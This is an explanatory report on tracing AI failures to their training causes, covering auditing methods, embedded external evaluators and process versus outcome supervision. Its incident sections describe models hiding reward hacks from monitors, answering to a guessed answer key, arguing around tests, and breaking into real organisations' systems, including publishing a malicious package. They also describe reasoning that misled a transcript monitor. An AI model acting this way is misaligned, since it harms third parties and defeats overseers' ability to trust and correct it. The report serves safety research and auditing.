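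$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The last term is the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, describes how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises as the parameters move. The first gradient measures how much the behaviour depends on each parameter.

A model with a single parameter, $\theta$, illustrates this. It learns how many compliments to put in a reply by averaging five examples, which contain 2, 2, 3, 3 and 10 compliments, so it gives 4. If the loss for an example with $y$ compliments is $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$, the gradient is $\theta-y$ and $H$ is 1.

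| Example removed | Estimated change | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 compliments | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| 3 compliments | +0.2 | +0.25 |
| 10 compliments | −1.2 | −1.5 |

The estimate correctly identifies the example with ten compliments as the main cause, although it understates the effect of every example.

The formula has several problems when applied to a large model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, $H$ would have about $5\times10^{21}$ entries, so researchers have to use a much cruder approximation. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and the formula ignores the order in which the model saw the data. The most important problem for finding causes is that many examples may teach the same thing. AuditBench's document-trained models each learned from 40,000 documents. Removing any one would change almost nothing, so a search for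 a single responsible document would find none.

The natural remedy is to remove whole data sets instead. The result is less precise, but a developer can act on it. This also takes a lot of compute, because with ten data sets, testing each by itself takes ten more training runs, and testing every pair takes another 45.

Auditors can also compare saved copies of a model from before and after a training stage. If a behaviour appears in the later copy and not in the earlier one, the stage in between evidently had something to do with it. This is much cheaper than retraining, but it can mislead when two stages act together. Consider a model trained in the same order as the hidden-objective model, with documents first and reward training afterwards. These figures are invented:

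| Trained on the documents | Given the reward training | Replies showing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2% |
| Yes | No | 5% |
| No | Yes | 10% |
| Yes | Yes | 60% |

An auditor with the saved copies would see the rate go from 2% to 5% to 60% and attribute nearly all of the increase to the reward training. But reward training without the documents produces a rate of only 10%. The two stages add 11 points when used separately, and the other 47 appear only when the model goes through both, so removing either stage would prevent most of the problem. An auditor who applied the earliest-error rule used for agent logs would instead blame the documents. To see that both stages matter, the auditor needs the result in the third row, which requires another training run because no saved copy had the reward training without the documents.

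Comparing activations can reveal more than comparing answers. Sheshadri and colleagues report that Minder and colleagues gave an AI agent the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data). The agent inferred the subject of that data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. A later paper, *Simple LLM baselines are competitive for model diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026), casts some doubt on how much elaborate comparison methods add. And an auditor who traces a fault to fine-tuning data about AI regulation still doesn't know whether the model now favours or opposes regulation.

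### What auditors may see and publish

Anyone with an account can look for bad behaviour in a released model, but looking for the cause usually requires training data, saved copies of the model or records of training decisions, all of which the developer controls. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that outsiders have often tested only the final version shortly before release, too late to catch problems that arise during development or in the developer's own use of the model. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting auditors work inside the companies.

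*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted content.

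Earlier reviews show how much such terms can vary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A reviewer who sees only the company's report can spot gaps in its reasoning but has little chance of discovering a cause that the company missed.

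METR had much more data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on redacted material. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but it publicly disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold, which METR thought the models might already have crossed.

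OpenAI divided the work among Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Some of their access is well suited to finding causes. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample saved copies of the model from different points in the run, along with records of what the model did in training and what the monitors flagged. METR can use these to look for the point at which a behaviour first appeared, but it would still need reruns to separate the effects of two stages.

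According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. One of the pilot's four questions is directly about the cause of such behaviour, namely whether training gives models an incentive for it. OpenAI will provide relevant training data and records of changes it made during training. Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

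Transluce has a narrower task, described in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December 2026, assessing how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour. They will see the unedited written reasoning of a handful of models and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI will decide whether to grant requests for anything more. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access, but it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

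Restrictions on publication are likely to affect findings about causes more than findings about behaviour. Readers can check a report that a released model flatters people by trying the model themselves, but to check that a particular data set made it do so, they have to rely on evidence from inside the company, much of which the company may redact. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A published comparison between an internal model and its released successor would therefore have to omit the internal model's results. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the full version, so at least one body other than the management can check the reasoning.

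The same problem arises with what staff say. An engineer may be the only person who remembers why a reward was changed halfway through training. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from such a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when employees who are not on a pre-approved list approach Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. It also reports an objection from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen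 the arrangements over time.

Neither company had an established practice to follow. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The most useful minimum for tracing causes would probably be saved copies of the model from every major training stage and a searchable index of the training data, since an auditor cannot reconstruct either afterwards.

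### Planted faults and unplanned ones

Researchers who plant a fault in a model know both the faulty behaviour and its cause, but AuditBench scores only whether the agent identifies the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues could also have asked the agent which of the two first-stage methods produced each model and scored its answers, but the published success rates do not cover that question.

An unplanned fault may come from several causes acting together, such as a slight bias in the ratings, a badly worded instruction and something the model picked up from the internet. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they gave their models narrow extra training on a single behaviour, which changes a small and fairly easy to interpret part of a model's internal representations. Faults that emerge more diffusely could be harder to find. On the other hand, their models were specifically trained not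 to admit the behaviour, and many unplanned faults will not be hidden. Because nobody knows which kind of planted model most resembles a future one, they recommend testing auditing tools on many kinds.

All 56 models also have something wrong with them, and the agent knows this from the start. The success rates therefore don't show how often it would accuse a sound model, which matters a great deal if real faults are rare. Suppose that one model in 20 has a serious hidden fault, and that an audit finds it 58% of the time but also reports a fault in 10% of sound models. The chance that an accusation is correct is then

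$$\frac{0.05\times0.58}{0.05\times0.58+0.95\times0.10}\approx 0.23$$

so about three accusations in four would be false. The 10% is a guess, and measuring the real figure would require a set of models with no known faults.

Even that would be difficult, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing quirks before planting new ones. They note that an agent may find problems other than the planted one. An agent that reported only one of those other problems would have been marked wrong, even if the problem was real.

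## Evidence from real training runs and incidents

When a fault arises by accident, nobody knows the cause in advance. Developers have to infer it from what the model wrote and did, then test their explanation by changing something and observing the result. Google and Anthropic each published an account of such an investigation in the autumn of 2026.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor that reads this text can sometimes find out why a model did something, which the action alone may not reveal. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an example from the training of the company's model Claude Mythos 5. The model concluded that the right answer to a problem was 7, then answered 6 because it thought the answer key probably had 6. Someone who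 saw only the answer would suspect bad arithmetic and might give the model more practice. Someone who read the reasoning would have reason to check the answer key and the reward instead.

Anthropic searched its training runs for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint and argued its way around it. In 42% of the episodes flagged for Mythos 5, the model argued that the tests would not check what it was doing. In 16% it guessed at the answer key, and in 13% it found a loophole in the instructions. A developer would fix the first problem by changing the tests, the second by changing the answer key, and the third by rewording the instructions.

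All this depends on the model's reasoning being related to its behaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) proposes ways to measure that. Some of its tests change the model's input and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the result. Others check whether the monitor can tell how the model reached its answer. Both kinds of test come closer to testing attribution than counting the bad actions a monitor catches.

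*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from UK AISI, the British government institute that tests frontier models, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that monitorability will decline further as models become more intelligent. The OpenAI researchers studied how much a model can do without writing any reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning contains, and they call both measures imperfect proxies. A model that needs no written reasoning may leave nothing to read, and one with good control can leave out what a monitor needs to see.

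### A penalty that reached the reasoning

A developer can accidentally make a model's reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing a program that works only on the test inputs.

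Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, and no production model came from it. Over the course of training, the features of solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start correspond to 126 at the end:

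| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, openly mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%, much less than the vocabulary did. The model may have written less about each hack or used milder words. A developer who tracked the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement and credited the penalty, even though the model was cheating more.

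Tracing a single hack also became harder. If a program returns a fixed answer for one particular input, the code alone doesn't show whether this is a deliberate trick or a line left over from debugging. At the start of training, the model mentioned the hack in its reasoning in about nine cases out of ten. By the end, an overseer who had noticed something suspicious in the solution would have had to guess whether it was deliberate in more than a third of cases.

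Google identified the cause with a second, comparable run, made after the thoughts were no longer visible. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is a counterfactual test like the ones for agent logs, except that it changes a training condition instead of a step. It is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning made the model less open, but weaker evidence about the rise in hacking itself, because the comparison concerns what the model wrote. The researchers could calculate the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention only because they could recognise hacks from the solutions.

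Hiding the reasoning from the penalty may not always prevent training from distorting it. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments that penalised a small Qwen model for using certain words in its final output. Because the reasoning comes first and influences the output, training also reinforces innocent-looking reasoning if it tends to lead to an acceptable output. Google's comparison run showed no obvious effect of this kind.

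Developers could also stop penalising the hacks a monitor detects. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that a monitor whose verdicts feed into the reward can stop catching hacks later in training, because the model learns hacks the monitor misses. Their method confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, chosen in advance so that developers don't have to search for it later. They delete these parameters after training, which can remove undetected hacks too. So far they have tried this only with small models and simple monitors.

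Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, try to repair the reasoning afterwards. They reward a model when its reasoning $C$ is informative about its output $Y$, in the sense of mutual information:

$$I(C;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid C)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output, and $H(Y\mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning. Monitoring improved for all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded, including one trained against a monitor. But reasoning can predict an output without explaining it. For example, "The answer is 6" predicts the answer 6 perfectly but leaves out the guess about the answer key.

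### Four break-ins with several causes

Anthropic's incidents took place during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find information hidden on a fictional organisation's computer. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All three involved a test environment from Irregular, an outside evaluation partner. Anthropic found a fourth in August while collecting transcripts for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

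The incidents involved four models and seven runs. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that test new packages.

Before any model misbehaved, a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. The prompt falsely stated that the model had no internet access, and none of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models then saw plenty of evidence that the systems were real, but mostly explained it away or ignored what it implied.

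The earliest-error rule would select the configuration error, since Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened in an isolated environment. Isolating the environment is the quickest fix, but an investigation that stopped there would miss the models' part in the failure. An accidental connection cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions even though the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

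Anthropic's diagnosis changed within six weeks. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models had apparently mistaken real targets for simulated ones. At the end of August, TechSpot reported, the company spoke of a "failure of operational security" and conceded that its models were not "perfectly aligned". In September, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation and concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. They had read evidence in whatever way justified continuing (biased reasoning) and had persisted with a task even when this could cause harm (recklessness). Anthropic had based its July account on what Mythos 5 wrote about its situation, and now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

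The researchers tested what Mythos 5 could have known by showing its tool results, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the incident. The model could evidently recognise the signs, so the context of the long run must have affected how it read them.

### Re-running the incidents

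The researchers then looked for causes by editing the transcripts. They cut a transcript off shortly before a harmful action, changed or added something, let the model continue, and used another model to record whether it went ahead. The starting points differ between experiments, so each row below should be read separately:

| Model | What the researchers added | Went ahead without it | Went ahead with it |
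|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | about 45% | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope, just before the next action | 100% | 10% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record suggesting that the company was real | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

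Opus 4.7 had already recognized that its target was a real company. It attacked because it assumed it had permission, and mostly stopped when something contradicted that assumption. With the notice in place, nearly all of the remaining contact was read-only.

Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain. With the added signs, it wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but it went ahead about as often. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore seems to have had little effect on whether it continued. Belief did matter when the evidence was unambiguous. When a line of output stated that the machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The scope reminders suggest that momentum also played a part, because a clear instruction had less effect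 after a few turns of the model's own activity.

The test's design contributed more directly to the internal research model's incident. The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it on the internet. When the researchers gave the model permission to give up if the environment had failed, it gave up every time within four turns of finding the target gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end its task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from doing so, and it tried seven more times.

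These reruns are better evidence than the models' own explanations, but they begin partway through a run, so the model may simply be continuing a pattern of bad behaviour already in the transcript. Anthropic also doesn't report a rerun without the false statement about internet access, so its contribution is unknown.

The researchers also used a tool that translates the models' activations into prose. At 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output described them as real. If the output is accurate, the model had a doubt that its written reasoning left out. But the tool sometimes invents things, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

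### Reasoning that misled the monitor

Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would have caught the first three incidents. When the transcripts included Mythos 5's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning referred to a simulation and this led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research on the same weakness, in which monitoring fails when the reasoning is the main clue.

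The internal research model produced the opposite result. The monitor flagged none of the actions or tool results by themselves, and it would probably have missed the incident if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. An overseer could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without. On these figures, the two passes together would have caught all three incidents, though Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms a second pass would add. A disagreement between the passes would also show that the verdict depended on the model's account of itself.

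### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic searched its training data and saved copies of its models for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of training episodes early in reinforcement learning and in 2.0% late in it. If training had rewarded such reasoning directly, the rate should have risen.

Anthropic's decision to release the second of two versions of Mythos 5 looks like a contributing cause. Training for the first included some early exercises designed to teach the model to respect boundaries, for instance by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. Training for the second left these out and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version more usable. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within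 the usual variation between runs, so Anthropic released it.

Later, the researchers returned to a copy saved midway through training and continued from it with a broader set of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the midway copy averaged about 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the new version about 2.8. Auditors need extra training runs like this one to separate the effects of different stages. Anthropic now regards leaving the exercises out as a mistake, but the result does not prove that the omission caused the incident. The new exercises were more extensive than the ones left out, and nobody can rerun the original test on the unreleased version and know that everything else was the same.

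Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can read what the model did and dispute the company's interpretation. Anthropic did not publish the activations, the training data or the transcripts from the other incidents. METR agreed to investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. This gave at least one outside group a chance to look for causes Anthropic had missed.

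### Blaming the person in the loop

Nobody was approving each action in Anthropic's tests, which ran for 10 to 34 hours. But workplaces often assign someone to supervise the agent, and that person is easy to blame when something goes wrong. In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for failures over which they had little control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

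In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh argue that people supervising AI agents can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the system, can see enough of what it is doing and have enough control over it. For example, a supervisor who has a pause button but can't see what the agent is doing may not know when to press it.

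Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows that a wrong approval can be reasonable. Researchers there asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's method was to calculate averages for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used data from one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly moved at about the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team noticed the problem only when it reviewed how the agent had worked.

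In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the graph looks plausible. A scientist who approved the result would appear careless afterwards, even though nothing on the screen showed the error.

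Reading the whole log is not always realistic. Passi and Singh cite a simple question about the birthplaces of American presidents, which took a team of five agents 90 messages and 7,230 words to answer. At 240 words a minute, reading the log to check that answer would take half an hour.

This matters for the recoverability-aware definition, which can attribute a failure to whichever component had the duty to catch it. When that component is a human reviewer, the duty alone is not enough to justify blame. An investigator could first give the same record to several equally qualified people, with the same time limit, and count how many find the error. If almost none do, the fault lies in the design of the review, and replacing the reviewer would not help.

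Passi and Singh want organisations that deploy agents to secure access to logs and a right to independent review before adopting a system. They write, "Auditability should not depend on vendor goodwill after something goes wrong." These logs would also protect supervisors, who otherwise cannot show what they were able to see.

### The limits of a few cases

Google's evidence consists of one small training run and one comparison. Anthropic's covers seven runs, all in environments from the same partner. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's July warning that the first three incidents were isolated and not part of a controlled comparison. It also quotes outsiders who questioned whether the models had escaped on their own and whether the announcement was partly marketing. People who have only a company's summary can't settle either question.

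Companies also choose which failures to investigate and publish. Anthropic began its search of 481 million transcripts by looking for signs of internet access, so the search could not show how often models reason in a biased way while doing harm offline. Developers might be more willing to publish failures whose causes they have found, which would make failures look easier to trace than they are.

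Even with more cases, the true cause would still be unknown. Anthropic relied heavily on models to classify the transcripts and could not check every classification by hand. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. They have more confidence in comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts than in any single percentage, because a badly calibrated grader would affect both sides in much the same way.

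In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had concluded that at least part of its surroundings was fake. This time it was right, so the simulation cannot show whether the newer models would behave better on real systems.

The link between training and behaviour may become easier to measure. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Anthropic had to infer these pressures for biased reasoning from a few saved copies of the model and one extra training run, because it had not tracked the trait closely before the incidents.

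## What attributability costs in capability and coverage

Developers are more likely to adopt a protocol that makes failures traceable if its drawbacks are small. The trained model might perform worse, the protocol might need more labour or computing, or it might cover fewer tasks and catch fewer failures. These three drawbacks need separate treatment because a protocol can do worse on one and better on another. Step labels, for example, are expensive to collect, but a model trained with them may be better at mathematics.

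### The case for each kind of supervision

Most of the evidence on performance comes from comparing process supervision with outcome supervision. The best argument for process supervision is that an overseer tracing an error and a model learning from it need the same information. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 7, a bad mark for the final answer counts against all ten steps, while step labels show that the first six were fine. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) argues that this makes learning easier. It also considers process supervision safer, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. The paper reports a negative "alignment tax" for process supervision, meaning that the safer method improved performance instead of reducing it.

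The case for outcome supervision is that it scales. A program can check millions of final answers with almost no effort. Nobody has to understand how the model reached them, so the model can find methods that no labeller would have thought of. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of chip design, where a computer can measure a layout's area and power use, but only an expert could judge each design decision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that models can exploit process rewards more easily if developers specify them badly.

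### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. One version imitated human-written solutions, which counts as process supervision because it teaches every step. Another learned from its own attempts that reached the right final answer. Each version then made 96 attempts at every test problem and chose one.

| What the model learned from | How it chose an attempt | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
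|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

Process supervision did not reduce accuracy, and the reasoning was sounder. The figures in the last column are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. In the second row, the figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a fault and 31.7% if one was enough.

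The researchers also found that sound reasoning does not always require step labels. When they trained the second version against the outcome-trained reward model, instead of directly on final answers, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. That reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, but its scores agreed more often with human step labels (85%) than with its own training labels (77%). Recognising a bad step was probably easier for the model than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a bad step usually makes the final answer wrong.

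Lightman and colleagues used GPT-4 and the harder MATH problems. They trained one reward model on steps and another on outcomes, then had each pick the best of many solutions written by a fixed model. The step-trained model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

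The two large reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed. Process supervision did better again, and its lead grew with the amount of data. Lightman and colleagues think this explains why Uesato and colleagues, who had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, saw so little difference in accuracy.

However, Lightman and colleagues did not use their reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. Picking from a fixed set of solutions puts limited pressure on a reward model, whereas reinforcement learning keeps pushing the model being trained toward whatever scores well, including solutions that score well by mistake.

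### Why DeepSeek set step scores aside

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model of about 660 billion parameters to reason, using simple rules to check its answers. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares them with one another. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, the algorithm makes it more or less likely according to its advantage:

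$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

DeepSeek's researchers suspected that teaching a model human patterns of reasoning would limit what it could discover. They trained a model without step labels, and its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It learned to write longer solutions, check its work and try alternatives.

They avoided both kinds of learned reward model for reasoning tasks because models learn to exploit them in long training runs and retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists two further objections to scoring steps: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The team abandoned step scores early in the project.

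DeepSeek's success shows that a model can become very good at mathematics without process supervision, but not that process supervision would have made it worse. *DeepSeek-R1* uses a training curve to show a model exploiting a reward model, but that reward model scored helpfulness, not steps. As the helpfulness scores rose, the trained model became worse at programming contests. This is a reason to distrust long training against any learned score, whether for steps or outcomes.

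### Comparisons from 2026

One way to test step rewards without a learned reward model is to compare each step with a known solution. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, did this with a Qwen model of only half a billion parameters. On GSM8K, the process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution. They mixed it with a reward for the final answer:

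$$R=\lambda R_{\text{process}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{outcome}}$$

| Weight on steps, $\lambda$ | Right answers (1,319 problems) | Sound reasoning (45 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | – |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | – |
| 0 | 53.8% | 40% |

Rewarding only steps produced the most correct answers but the least coherent reasoning. Each matching calculation earned a reward, and the model wrote long solutions that repeated steps or contradicted themselves. Adding a small reward for the final answer fixed most of this and lowered accuracy by less than three points. For an overseer, the mixture looks much better than either extreme. But Palandye and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the dip at 0.1 may be chance, and the 22% represents only ten of 45 problems.

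Rewarding learned step scores instead of outcomes lowered accuracy in *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), which trained Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. The smaller model's average accuracy was 24.8% under ordinary GRPO, but 10.0% when the product of a process reward model's scores replaced the outcome reward. The larger model lost only about a percentage point. Training had fitted the solutions to one particular reward model, which gave them an average score of 0.51, while a different process reward model gave them 0.03.

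VeriGate uses step scores only when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong. In that case all the rewards in GRPO are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model would otherwise learn nothing from those answers. This happens often on hard problems: if a model solves a problem 2% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 85% of the time. When they do, VeriGate gives each step credit for its own score and the scores of the steps that follow, and compares this credit across the failed attempts.

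VeriGate raised the average score from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger one. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative improvements, which exaggerate changes on tests where both methods score low. Going from two correct answers to three on a 30-question competition test counts as a 50% improvement. An improved version of GRPO that used only outcomes reached 26.6% with the smaller model, 1.2 points below VeriGate.

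### Repairing the first wrong step

A located error can also be useful as a place to start a correction. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recycling Failures*, used a process reward model to find the first wrong step in a failed solution. They kept everything before that step and had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write the rest. The model in training then learned from the repaired solution. These are the average scores of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six mathematics tests:

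| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome rewards only | 39.2% |
| Step scores added to the reward | 37.7% |
| Whole solutions replaced | 43.4% |
| Repair from the first wrong step, by a weaker teacher | 44.6% |
| Repair from the first wrong step, by DeepSeek-R1 | 46.6% |

The same kind of step score lowered accuracy when used as a reward but raised it when used to locate errors. Much of that gain comes from the help of a stronger teacher model, so the fair comparison is with replacing whole solutions, which also used a teacher. Repairing solutions did better by 3.2 points, and by 1.2 points even with a weaker teacher. Cutting each solution at a random step would show how much of this advantage comes from finding the error and how much from keeping part of the model's own work.

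These studies disagree less than they appear to. A step score that is usually right helps developers choose among solutions or find a mistake. Training a model to maximise a learned score is riskier, because the model can learn to produce outputs that the score wrongly rates highly. Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained a reward model to write critiques and rewarded similarity to human ones. Late in training, the model kept repeating the same critique, and its process reward rose as its outcome reward fell. Palandye and colleagues derived their step rewards from known solutions, which made the rewards harder to exploit, although they still encouraged rambling.

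Outcome rewards carry a different risk because they can encourage a model to guess the answer and invent the reasoning (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*).

### The price of readable work

When trained without any reward for readability, DeepSeek's first reasoning model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution. The researchers later added a reward for the share of words in the right language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. Keeping to one language is a very modest form of readability, so the result is only weak evidence of how much capability a model would lose if its reasoning had to be easy to check.

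Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models directly for legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A small verifier learned to predict whether solutions were correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong ones that would fool it. As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions and worse at checking the sneaky prover's.

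The helpful prover became more accurate during training, but less so than it would have if trained for correctness alone, a difference Recchia and colleagues call a "modest cost to overall accuracy". This is some of the clearest evidence that legibility can reduce performance, although the problems were only grade-school mathematics.

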